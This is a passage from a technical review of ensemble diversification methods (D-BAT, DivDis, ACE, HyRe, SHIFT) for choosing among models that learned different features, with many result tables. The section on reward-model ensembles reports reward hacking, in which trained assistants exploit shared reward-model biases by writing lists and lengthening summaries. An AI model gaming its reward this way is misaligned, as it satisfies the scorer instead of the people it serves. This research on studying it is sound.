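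D-BAT is based on the assumption that some rule, the intended one, is optimal on both the training data and the new data. The intended rule is then among those that fit the training data best, so the first model's error on the new data cannot exceed its disagreement there with whichever of those rules contradicts it most. D-BAT trains the second model to approximate that rule. If the two models disagree a lot on the new data, the first could be badly wrong, and the second is a candidate to replace it.

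Pagliardini and colleagues prove that training a second model to disagree with the first on unlabelled inputs works in a simple case. Each input has a colour and a shape, both coded as 0 or 1, and both equal the label throughout training. The first model uses colour. In the unlabelled inputs, colour and shape have different values, so a second model that disagrees with the first must predict the shape value. It must also predict the shared value when colour and shape match, because those are the training examples. The second model must therefore follow shape on every input.

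They also tried training both models at once, which sometimes worked. On a two-dimensional task of their own, however, this produced two fairly complicated boundaries and missed the simple one that ordinary training finds. They prefer to keep the simple boundary because nobody knows in advance whether the simplest feature is spurious. Training the models one after the other guarantees that the set includes the ordinary solution.

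Maximal disagreement is harder to extend to more than two models. With two labels, a third model cannot contradict both of the others on an input where they disagree. If those two are fully confident, the penalty is lowest when the third gives each label a probability of one half, which doesn't amount to a reading. Independence doesn't have this limit, because three or more features can all vary independently.

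### Which measure of difference is better?

Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is "theoretically the wrong measure to use". They consider a version of the two-dimensional task in which the unlabelled points lie only in the two quadrants without labels. The table compares three possible second rules with "upper or lower", assuming the unlabelled points are spread evenly. The disagreement rate is the share of unlabelled points on which the two rules differ.

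| Second rule | Four quadrants: disagreement rate | Four quadrants: mutual information | Two quadrants: disagreement rate | Two quadrants: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper or lower (a copy) | 0% | 1 bit | 0% | 1 bit |
| Diagonal | 25% | 0.19 bits | 50% | 0 bits |
| Left or right | 50% | 0 bits | 100% | 1 bit |

When the points lie in only two quadrants, "left or right" always contradicts "upper or lower". Their mutual information is then at its maximum, so minimising it selects the diagonal, while maximising disagreement selects "left or right". The objection is correct for this version of the task, but Lee and colleagues used points in all four quadrants, where both measures select "left or right".

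Disagreement has the opposite weakness. If the first model is already right about most of the new inputs, a strong penalty can make the second give wrong answers in order to differ. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this and used values of α from 1 down to 0.000001, depending on the data and network. They found that larger networks needed weaker penalties because they could more easily disagree on the unlabelled images without using different features to classify the training images. Lee and colleagues cited this same failure as their reason for avoiding opposition. Both methods therefore depend on how often the readings disagree in the unlabelled data.

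D-BAT beat an ordinary network on images where a spurious feature matched the label perfectly in training. On handwritten digits where that feature was colour, the ordinary network scored 12% once the colours were random, and the better of two D-BAT models scored 90%. On the images that combine digits and vehicles, the ordinary network scored 50% and the better D-BAT model scored 73%. The D-BAT score dropped to 58% when the unlabelled images showed animals and other objects in place of cars and trucks. Pagliardini and colleagues picked the better model using labelled validation images in which the spurious feature was random, so these scores include the benefit of that selection.

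*DIVE* (2024) extends training by disagreement to graphs, in which the data consists of points and the links between them.

### Penalising similar gradients

The method of Teney and colleagues came first and needs no unlabelled data. It compares the gradients of the models' top scores with respect to the input, and adds this penalty for each pair of models g₁ and g₂ at every training example h:

δ(h) = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h).

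The dot product is large when the two gradients point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. Two models that fit the training data give nearly the same output at a training example. If their gradients differ there, their predictions should move apart as the input moves away from that example.

The table shows results on the four-part images. Each figure is the percentage accuracy of the best model or head in the set when only the named part of the image matched the label. Lee and colleagues ran the tests in the last two rows.

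| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound (only this part informative in training) | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 models with different seeds | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| Gradient penalty, 8 models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| Gradient penalty, 96 models | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Gradient penalty, 32 heads on a shared network | 99.6 | 50.7 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
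| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |

The gradient penalty can find all four features, and with 96 models it comes closest to the upper bounds on the three harder parts. DivDis achieves much of this with only four heads, but it also uses unlabelled images in which the four parts vary independently. Its best result for the photograph is barely above chance.

The gradient penalty also seems to scale poorly. It found only the digit when the models shared most of their weights, and again when Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the images. Pagliardini and colleagues also had trouble with it when they trained two classifiers on images that combined an easy pair of digits with a harder pair. They suggest that models' gradients can be at right angles in many ways while the models still use the same information. This fits the proof by Black and colleagues that models with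 different gradients can make the same predictions.

The benefits were small on ordinary photographs. Teney and colleagues trained 64 models to recognise activities such as climbing, then tested them on photographs taken in unfamiliar places. The penalty raised the best model's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%.

### How accurate is DivDis?

The main test used Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. In the standard version, about 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background. Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions, so bird and background both predicted every training label. They then measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background a model handles worst.

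Average accuracy can look acceptable even when a model has learned only the background. For example, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) trained ordinary classifiers on synthetic images with a spurious feature. Some averaged about 50% accuracy across the four groups, but were almost perfect on two and failed almost completely on the other two.

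On the modified Waterbirds images, Lee and colleagues compared methods that each used two models or heads:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, with the better member selected | 36.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 33.4% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Selecting the better member of an ordinary ensemble barely helped. DivDis used the same selection stage, so most of its advantage must come from having trained a better head. Unlike the ordinary ensemble, it had the benefit of training on unlabelled images that broke the link between bird and background. The comparison also puts the gradient penalty at a disadvantage, because Teney and colleagues used it with many more than two models. Without the term that discourages constant predictions, DivDis scored 77.5%.

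DivDis also did well on Camelyon17, a medical dataset where the competing readings are harder to name. The task is to detect tumours in images of lymph-node tissue from a hospital that contributed no training labels. DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with unlabelled images from a different hospital. The 88.8% figure is the fairer one to compare with DivDis, because both methods then used the unlabelled validation images. The difference between the two results is within the reported margins of error.

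DivDis gave a smaller improvement on the chest X-rays. Models were scored by the probability that they rank a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one. For patients who had no drain, DivDis raised this score from 0.717 to 0.737. A standard method that trains a network on its own predictions for unlabelled images reached 0.721, so the use of unlabelled data alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

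DivDis had its weakest result on the standard version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The usual task is to predict hair colour, which correlates with gender in the training set, with some exceptions. DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT ("just train twice"). JTT trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

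JTT's score depended on tuning with group-labeled validation images. When Lee and colleagues compared versions tuned only for average accuracy, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%. DivDis is therefore easier to tune when nobody knows what the spurious feature is. But if the training set contains exceptions and the developer can label the groups, a method that learns from those exceptions can do much better.

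DivDis can also do poorly when the training data has no exceptions to the spurious correlation. Lee and colleagues made four CelebA tasks of this kind, and DivDis had the best worst-group accuracy on three. On the fourth, in which wavy hair always went with high cheekbones, it scored 67.1%, while ordinary training scored 71.9%. This may be because DivDis trains its heads at the same time, so the penalty can push all of them away from the ordinary solution even when it is the best one available. D-BAT would have kept that solution as its first model.

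## When does the set leave out the intended reading?

Choosing later cannot recover a reading that the search never found. If both heads trained on the cow and camel photographs classify by background, extra labels will show that both are wrong about cows on sand, but choosing between them will not produce a rule that classifies by animal. A set has coverage if it includes the intended reading or something close to it.

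Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied coverage separately from the later choice of a model. They trained sets of models with D-BAT and DivDis and assumed that someone would always pick the best model in each set, so a low score meant that no model in the set did better. The scores depended heavily on the unlabelled data and the type of network.

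### How often the readings disagree

The first experiment returned to the two-dimensional task, with "left or right" as the intended reading and "upper or lower" as the rule that the first model learns. Benoit and colleagues varied the disagreement rate between these two rules. (They report its complement, the spurious ratio.) To compare only the losses, they used a version of DivDis that trains one model after another, as D-BAT does. They proved that the second model would learn these rules:

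| Disagreement rate | Second rule with D-BAT | Second rule with DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Left or right (intended) | Diagonal |
| 50% | Upper or lower, with the labels reversed | Left or right (intended) |

The 100% row is the case where the unlabelled points fall in only two quadrants and mutual information selects the diagonal. At 50%, the intended rule agrees with the first model on half of the unlabelled points, so D-BAT penalises it on those points even though it labels them correctly.

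The reversed rule in the table gets every training point wrong, so D-BAT would learn it only if the penalty for agreement outweighed the training loss. Among the straight boundaries that fit the training labels, "left or right" still disagrees most with "upper or lower", so a weaker penalty should lead D-BAT to learn "left or right" on this task.

It didn't solve the problem for either method on the images that combine digits and vehicles. D-BAT again did best at a disagreement rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%, and accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other rates. Neither tuning the penalty nor adding models recovered the lost accuracy. Both methods fell to chance as the disagreement rate approached zero, which is unavoidable because the unlabelled images then contain no cases that distinguish the readings.

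The right loss depends on how often the intended reading and the other readings differ on the new data, but the developer has to choose a loss before anyone knows what the other readings are.

### Why more models may not help

A large network can give almost any combination of labels to inputs outside its training set. With two possible labels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 new photographs, and only one is entirely correct. Benoit and colleagues proved that even a large and varied set of rules may contain none that comes close to the correct labels. For n new inputs, a set can contain 2n − 1 rules of which any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none labels more than half correctly.

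For example, seven rules might label four new photographs, all of cows. One rule labels all four "camel". Each of the other six labels a different pair "cow" and the remaining pair "camel". Any two rules agree on at most two photographs, so the set has all the diversity the methods are designed to produce, but no rule labels more than two photographs correctly.

Diversification works in practice because networks are more likely to learn some rules than others, even when the loss pushes them to differ. The choice of network should therefore matter, and Benoit and colleagues found that it did when they tried several architectures and pre-training methods on two datasets. These were the version of Waterbirds without exceptions and Office-Home, a collection of images of 65 kinds of object. For Office-Home, they trained on product pictures and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs. The second-best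 network scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best. No network was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of performance. The network with the third-highest ImageNet accuracy failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

Adding models did not close the gap. With its second-best network, D-BAT had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% on Waterbirds whether it trained two models or five. The comparison always used the best model in the set, so extra D-BAT models could not lower the score, and the unchanged score means that none of them improved on the first two. DivDis stayed between 48% and 52% with two to five heads. Its heads share a network and train together, so adding more can make all of them worse, and its performance declined as the number rose towards 64.

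This result may hold only for data with two main competing features, such as bird and background. On the images made of four parts, sets of 96 models trained with Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty learned the three harder features more reliably than sets of eight.

The best network can also change with the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a task from small photographs in which two unintended labellings fitted every training label. A simple fully connected network tended to learn one, and ResNet-18, a standard image network, tended to learn the other. The team kept the training data fixed and prepared two unlabelled sets. In the first, the intended labels always contradicted the labelling that the simple network tended to learn and were unrelated to the other. In the second, the two labellings swapped roles. D-BAT scored 89.2% with the simple network and 56.7% with ResNet-18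 on the first set, but 55.4% and 77.0% on the second. On both sets, it succeeded when the intended labels contradicted the labelling that the first model had learned.

### ACE: disagreeing on only some inputs

DivDis and D-BAT each work best at one particular disagreement rate. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this dependence with ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation"), which only requires the developer to supply a lower bound on the rate.

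Both heads learn to fit the labelled photographs as usual. For each unlabelled photograph x, ACE then calculates the probability of each way in which the heads could disagree. If the first head gives "cow" a probability of 0.7 and the second gives it 0.4, the probability of "cow, then camel" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the probability of "camel, then cow" is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. ACE selects the k photographs with the highest probability of the first kind of disagreement (call this group A) and the k with the highest probability of the second (group B). It trains the heads as if those disagreements were correct:

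(1/k) Σ_{x∈A} [−log p₁(cow|x) − log p₂(camel|x)] + (1/k) Σ_{x∈B} [−log p₁(camel|x) − log p₂(cow|x)].

These invented targets are called pseudo-labels. The remaining photographs add nothing to the loss, so the heads can agree on them without penalty. The heads begin with small accidental differences, and ACE amplifies them where they are already largest.

The lower bound sets k. With equal groups in a batch of 64 unlabelled images, a bound of 0.5 gives 16 images of each kind and a bound of 0.1 gives three. Daniels and colleagues raise the bound gradually from zero during training.

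Daniels and colleagues argue that a good loss should be a proper score, meaning that no answer gets a lower loss than the correct one. Here the correct answer is a pair of heads, one following the animal and the other the background. If a batch contains at least k cows on sand and k camels on grass, this pair can be fully confident about all the selected photographs, and its loss is then zero. If there are only ten cows on sand and k is 16, ACE must also select six photographs on which the readings agree, and it then penalises the correct pair. They prove that ACE's loss is a proper score exactly when the bound for each kind of disagreement is no higher than the true rate of that disagreement.

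By the same test, D-BAT's penalty is proper only when the readings disagree on every new input. DivDis's is proper only when they are statistically independent, which requires a disagreement rate of

r* = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q,

where p and q are the shares of new inputs that the two readings label "cow". This equals 50% if either reading labels half of the inputs "cow". If both label 80% of them "cow", it is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

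One kind of disagreement can be much more common than the other. In a version of CelebA where the training set contains only blond women and dark-haired men, dark-haired women make up 49% of the new images and blond men 1%. Splitting a total bound of 0.5 equally would require 25% of each. For unbalanced datasets, Daniels and colleagues set a single bound for the total and select the most likely disagreements of either kind.

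A proper score does not ensure that training will find the correct pair. Ordinary training also satisfies the definition, since the correct pair fits the training labels perfectly, but two copies of the background rule fit them perfectly too.

### How well does ACE work?

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image, text and synthetic datasets with complete spurious correlations, at disagreement rates from 10% to 100%. They measured how accurately the two heads captured both readings, using test labels to match heads to readings. ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best when the true rate was 10%, but got worse as the rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it beat the other methods at rates of 50% and above and did poorly below that. A bound that is too low therefore reduces accuracy even though the loss remains a proper score. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, in line with Benoit and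 colleagues' results.

They also used the ordinary version of Waterbirds, in which some training birds appear on the wrong background. The table gives percentages, with the spread between runs.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy for birds | Average accuracy for backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound of 0.5 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 90.7 ± 1.1 |
| DivDis | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 72.9 ± 1.3 |
| ACE, bound of 0.1 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 3.6 |
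| Standard training | 51.1 ± 10.2 | 63.1 ± 2.9 |
| D-BAT | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 |

The difference between ACE and DivDis on birds is well within DivDis's spread. ACE has a clearer lead on backgrounds, which suggests its two heads separated the readings more cleanly. But it has this lead only with the higher bound; with a bound of 0.1, its worst-group accuracy was close to that of standard training.

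Daniels and colleagues call this sensitivity to the bound one of ACE's two main limits. They suggest estimating the bound by training with a range of values and measuring the loss on held-out data, which requires no labels for the new inputs. The loss should stay low until the bound exceeds the true disagreement rate, then rise. This gave a very strong signal on the synthetic images and a moderate one on more realistic ones. However, the method takes many training runs, and they used information about the true rate and the test results to choose the cut-off for an acceptable loss.

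Disagreement alone may also fail to produce the intended reading. Heads can fit the training labels and then differ on new inputs because of some unrelated feature, and a lower bound on how often they disagree does not determine which feature causes the disagreement.

### Managing without suitable unlabelled data

All three methods assume that the developer has unlabelled inputs from the new situations. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, try to do without them. Their method, SED, rewards models for disagreeing on hard examples from the training set itself. It weights the D-BAT penalty on training example n by

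α_n = ℓ_n / ℓ̄²,

where ℓ_n is the ensemble's loss on that example and ℓ̄ is the average loss in the batch. An example with twice the average loss has a weight of 1 when the average is 2, and a weight of 4 once the average has fallen to 0.5. The models therefore feel little pressure to disagree early in training, when a high loss says little about which examples are really hard.

To make this computationally feasible on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, SED compares only one random pair of models per batch and trains only the last two layers of a pre-trained network. Rubinstein and colleagues tested the models on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. With 50 models, averaging the predictions gave 53.8% accuracy, compared with 48.5% for an ensemble with varied training settings. The best single model scored 45.8% with SED and 45.6%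 with varied settings.

SED made almost no difference when single models were compared, which is the comparison that matters for coverage. Its ensembles improved because their members' errors cancelled out. Disagreement can also grow without better coverage. In one version of SED, tuned to recognise corrupted images, the five models gave five different labels to virtually every ordinary validation image, so at least four were wrong each time.

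SED also has few useful examples to draw on when a spurious correlation is complete. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, the hard examples might be blurred cows or unusual camels, but none will be a cow on sand. Models can disagree on these examples without separating the animal from the background.

Another option, which Rubinstein and colleagues note others have tried, is to generate the missing inputs. A generated picture of a cow on sand could serve as a distinguishing case. But the image generator would need to combine animals and backgrounds in ways that the training set never does, so it would have part of the same coverage problem. It could also only vary features that it had learned to separate.

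### Do reward models share blind spots?

An ensemble of reward models can also leave out the intended reading. Each member is a candidate reading of what the raters want, and the ensemble is useful only if some members score a bad response correctly when others score it too high.

*Helping or Herding?* trained 25 reward models from five pre-training runs for each task and model size. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But when two models from different pre-training runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half of the time.

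This variety did not prevent some kinds of reward hacking. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training against an ensemble of five reward models, the assistant wrote lists about half of the time, and it did the same after training against each of three members alone. In a summarisation task, training against an ensemble doubled the length of the summaries. The team suggests that training pushes a language model towards responses unlike any that the raters compared, where the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

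*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) treats each reward model in such an ensemble as an independent draw from one training process, whose average reward function is r̄. It proves that a language model trained on the mean of n reward models approaches the performance of one trained on r̄, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Quadrupling the ensemble therefore halves the gap, but if r̄ differs from what the raters want, the language model ends up optimising the error that the reward models share.

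Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimate how much independent information a panel of such judges provides. If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces random error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. They found that a panel of four was worth about 1.5. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure could be higher, because they measured errors against the scores of another model. Any noise in those scores looks like an error that all four judges share. They also used small models and few tasks.

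Judges from different model families did not prevent reward hacking in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which trained a language model on the average score from four such judges, one of them the model itself. Training still collapsed at a late stage, as it had when the model was the only judge. Models can also share errors for no visible reason. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

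Whether a larger ensemble helps depends on which errors its members share. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, three of them from one developer. All five gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure", so an average of their scores would too. But an older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. Averaging could cancel some of this length bias.

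Developers can add some variety to an ensemble by building its reward models on different base models, which are pre-trained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. When asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one "love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. An ensemble built on only one of these base models would share its bias. Mixing them would expose the difference, but because the difference comes from pre-training, neither bias necessarily reflects what the raters wanted.

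Disagreement between judges cannot reveal an error that they all make. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that the same scores are consistent with more than one true level of quality. If every judge gives a long-winded answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge may have added three points for length. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions about the errors. An answer key can provide this evidence for mathematics problems. Such evidence is harder to get for open-ended requests, where the two outside models that Afrin and Shihab used as references tended slightly to rank responses in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.21.

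## How is one reading chosen, and how much information does that take?

If the set includes the intended reading, finding it can take very little information. Once a developer has both the animal rule and the background rule, the correct label for one cow on sand is enough to choose between them. This step, called disambiguation, usually uses new labels, but it can also use an examination of how each model arrives at its output.

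### Counting the questions

Suppose a developer has eight candidate readings, one of which is right about every photograph, and an expert who reliably answers the question "Is this a cow?" On a well-chosen photograph, four of the readings predict "cow" and four predict "camel", so the expert's answer rules out four. A second photograph can cut the remaining readings to two, and a third can cut them to one. In general, N readings take about log₂ N answers if every question splits the remaining readings in half. Seven answers are enough for 100 readings, and 20 for a million. No strategy can guarantee fewer, because k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^k readings.

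The developer needs more answers if no photograph splits the readings evenly. In the worst case, each photograph separates only one reading from all the others, so choosing among 100 readings could take 99 answers.

Unreliable answers also raise the number. If the expert is wrong with probability p, each answer provides at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. For an expert who is wrong 10% of the time, this is 0.53 bits instead of 1, so the developer needs roughly twice as many answers and can't discard a reading after a single conflict.

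Readings that are nearly identical cause the most trouble when the developer labels cases at random. Lee and colleagues prove that a developer can find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ by labelling

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

random cases, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. The table gives approximate values of m for a 95% chance of success.

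| Difference in error rate | 2 heads | 100 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percentage points | 35 | 66 |
| 10 percentage points | 880 | 1,660 |
| 1 percentage point | 88,000 | 166,000 |

Choosing among 50 times as many heads takes less than twice as many labels, but detecting a difference one fifth as large takes 25 times as many. The formula is conservative because it also covers cases where every head makes mistakes. If one of two heads is perfect and they disagree on 1% of cases, labeling 299 random cases gives a 95% chance of including one where they disagree, which is enough to identify the perfect head.

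Choosing the wrong one of two nearly identical heads lowers average accuracy only slightly. The choice can still matter if the few cases on which they differ are important, such as patients with a collapsed lung who have not yet been treated.

### Which cases should the developer label?

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose between the heads that DivDis trains. The most efficient in their tests was active querying, which looks for the unlabelled cases where the heads disagree most. It gives each case x the score

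Σ_{i≠j} |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|,

where f_i(x) is the probability that head i assigns to "cow". A cow on sand might get 0.95 from one head and 0.10 from the other, while a cow on grass gets 0.97 and 0.96. The developer labels the m cases with the highest scores and keeps the head that gets most of them right.

When the heads are fully confident, this score is highest for cases that split them evenly, as the halving strategy requires. However, DivDis selects all m cases at once. With four heads, every selected case might separate the same two heads from the other two, so the answers would not distinguish between the two heads in the winning pair. Choosing each case after seeing the previous answer would avoid this.

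With random querying, the developer instead collects labels for a random sample of cases. The developer can do this before training the heads, but many of the labels will be for cases where the heads agree.

The third option needs no new labels. The visualisation technique Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Lee and colleagues applied it to a training image that combined a digit and a vehicle. Both heads gave the image the same label, but Grad-CAM highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other. The researchers knew the vehicle was the intended feature, so this one image was enough to choose a head. The technique would be less useful for two readings that rely on the same region, such as one based on an animal's shape and another based on its colour.

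### How many labels did DivDis need?

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two fine-tuning methods on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which the spurious correlation was complete. One method added labelled images from the missing groups to the ordinary training set. The other trained a network normally, then retrained its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. DivDis with 4 labels from the new distribution had higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128.

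This comparison counts only labels, but DivDis had already used unlabelled images from the new distribution to separate the two features. It then needed labels only to choose the better of its two trained heads, while the other methods needed them to learn the intended feature.

On the images of digits and vehicles, active querying found the better head with one label, and random querying found it with 32. The better head was right about 75% of the time, and a head that follows the digit would be right about 50% of the time. For this 25-point difference, the formula above gives 140 labels, far more than were needed here.

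### Why not average the heads?

Averaging the heads' predictions, as in an ordinary ensemble, avoids the choice but can lose the intended reading when the heads represent different ones. Suppose one head classifies by the animal and three classify by the background. For a cow on sand, the first head gives "cow" a probability of 1 and the others give it 0. The average is 0.25, so the ensemble predicts "camel" even though one head is correct.

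Averaging can also hide differences between people. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which response i has a quality score θ_i and the probability that a rater prefers i to j is

P(i ≻ j) = e^{θ_i} / (e^{θ_i} + e^{θ_j}).

A probability of 70% could mean that every rater prefers i 70% of the time, or that 70% of raters always prefer i and the rest always prefer j. In the second case, a model's prediction of 70% is correct for the group but not for any individual rater.

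Lee, Williams and colleagues tested this with artificial raters who had conflicting preferences (*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, 2024). The average of the ensemble's heads followed the raters' consensus, while individual heads came closer to individual raters' preferences.

### Reweighting the heads

Their method, HyRe ("hypothesis reweighting"), keeps all the heads but changes how much each one counts. It needs a few labelled examples from the user or task in question. If head k has a total loss of L_k on these examples, its weight is

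w_k = exp(−L_k) / Σ_j exp(−L_j),

or w_k ∝ exp(−L_k) for short. For classification, L_k is the number of errors.

Suppose three heads make 0, 1 and 3 errors. The exponentials of the negated error counts are 1, 0.37 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum, 1.42, gives weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Suppose also that the first head gives response A a 90% chance of being better than response B, and the other two give it 20%. The ensemble's estimate would be 43% with equal weights but is 69% with the new ones, so the ensemble now ranks A above B.

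The update is a generalised form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting weight of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the evidence. Each error reduces a head's weight, relative to the other heads, to 37% of what it would otherwise have been. Ordinary Bayes' rule would give the same reduction if about 27% of labels were wrong. HyRe therefore settles on one head more slowly than DivDis, but one mistaken label does less damage. In the cow and camel case, one label would give the animal head a weight of 0.73, and three would give it 0.95.

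A developer can adjust this caution by dividing the losses by a number τ, called the temperature. At a very low temperature, a single error practically eliminates a head, much as a conflicting example eliminated a hypothesis in Mitchell's version spaces. In a test on preference data, going from one labelled example to 20 raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point at the standard temperature of 1, but by only 0.02 points at a temperature of 0.01.

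The choice of loss matters for a similar reason. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one mislabelled example can reduce a head's weight almost to zero. On a set of requests that a chatbot should decline, HyRe with five examples reached 69.1% accuracy when it counted errors and 62.6% with cross-entropy.

### How well does HyRe work?

Lee, Williams and colleagues attached 100 heads to a reward model with two billion parameters. Each head included a fixed random component to make it differ from the others, since HyRe doesn't penalize heads for being similar. They tested the model on RewardBench, a suite of 27 datasets in which a reward model must score the better of two responses higher. The table shows accuracy in percent.

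| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.4 | 93.0 | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1 | 96.4 | 73.1 | 87.4 | 89.8 |
| HyRe, 1 example per distribution | 86.5 | 92.4 | 71.5 | 85.1 | 92.5 |
| HyRe, 5 examples per distribution | 88.5 | 95.0 | 72.5 | 90.3 | 93.1 |
| HyRe, 10 examples per distribution | 89.7 | 96.4 | 74.7 | 92.4 | 93.5 |
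| Best weights, chosen using the test answers | 93.1 | 98.3 | 83.4 | 96.7 | 94.9 |

Using one example was worse than using none. Five did little more than recover the accuracy lost by averaging, and ten gave a modest gain over the original model, though not on the hard chat questions. Each distribution needs its own examples, so ten for each of 27 datasets would be 270 in total, and the developer has to know which dataset a new case belongs to. The last row shows that much better weights existed than those chosen with ten examples. On a stronger model with eight billion parameters, ten examples raised accuracy from 94.0% to 95.0%.

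Choosing the examples carefully helped much less than it did with DivDis. HyRe can pick one example at a time using a score called BALD:

H(Σ_k w_k f_k(x)) − Σ_k w_k H(f_k(x)).

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty and is at most one bit for a yes-or-no question. If two equally weighted heads confidently disagree about a cow on sand, their average probability is 50%. The first term is one bit and the second is zero, so the score is one bit. If both heads give 50% for a blurred photograph, both terms are one bit and the score is zero. BALD therefore selects cases where the heads disagree rather than cases where they are all equally unsure.

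On RewardBench, BALD reached 84.3% with one example and 89.0% with 40, compared with 85.3% and 88.8% for random selection. Active querying had a large advantage in the digit and vehicle test, probably because the two heads followed clearly different features. HyRe's 100 heads overlap much more. After 20 examples, the weight was still spread as widely as if about 43 heads shared it equally.

Reweighting also can't adapt a model as far as fine-tuning can, because it can only combine existing heads. Adapting the ensemble to judge which responses were harmless raised its accuracy at this from 50.9% to 57.7%. A model fine-tuned for the same task reached 73.3%, but it was only 32.1% accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 64.2% for the reweighted ensemble.

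HyRe did no better than weighting the heads equally on four datasets from WILDS, a collection of tests for distribution shift. The four datasets covered online comments, product reviews, satellite images and wildlife photographs. On a fifth, the tumour dataset Camelyon17, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.2%, but the results varied by several points between runs. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that HyRe works best when people want different things, and that under other kinds of shift the heads may not cover the right behaviour.

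### When every available case gets the same answer

If the developer has no photographs of cows on sand or camels on grass, labels can't separate the animal rule from the background rule, and the only remaining evidence is inside the models.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on short professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model, then tried to remove the classifier's reliance on gender without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

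Their method, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that break a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features respond to something that a person can recognise, such as female pronouns. SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's output on the training biographies.
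2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biographies without those features.

The first step measures the effect of a feature a on an input x as

m(x | a = 0) − m(x),

where m is the classifier's loss. If the classifier gives "nurse" a probability of 0.9 for a nurse's biography, and this falls to 0.5 without the feature, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.69 and the effect is about 0.59. Measuring this separately for every feature would be slow, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients.

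They found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant. The table shows how often each classifier's output matched the person's profession and gender on a test set with equal numbers of all four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
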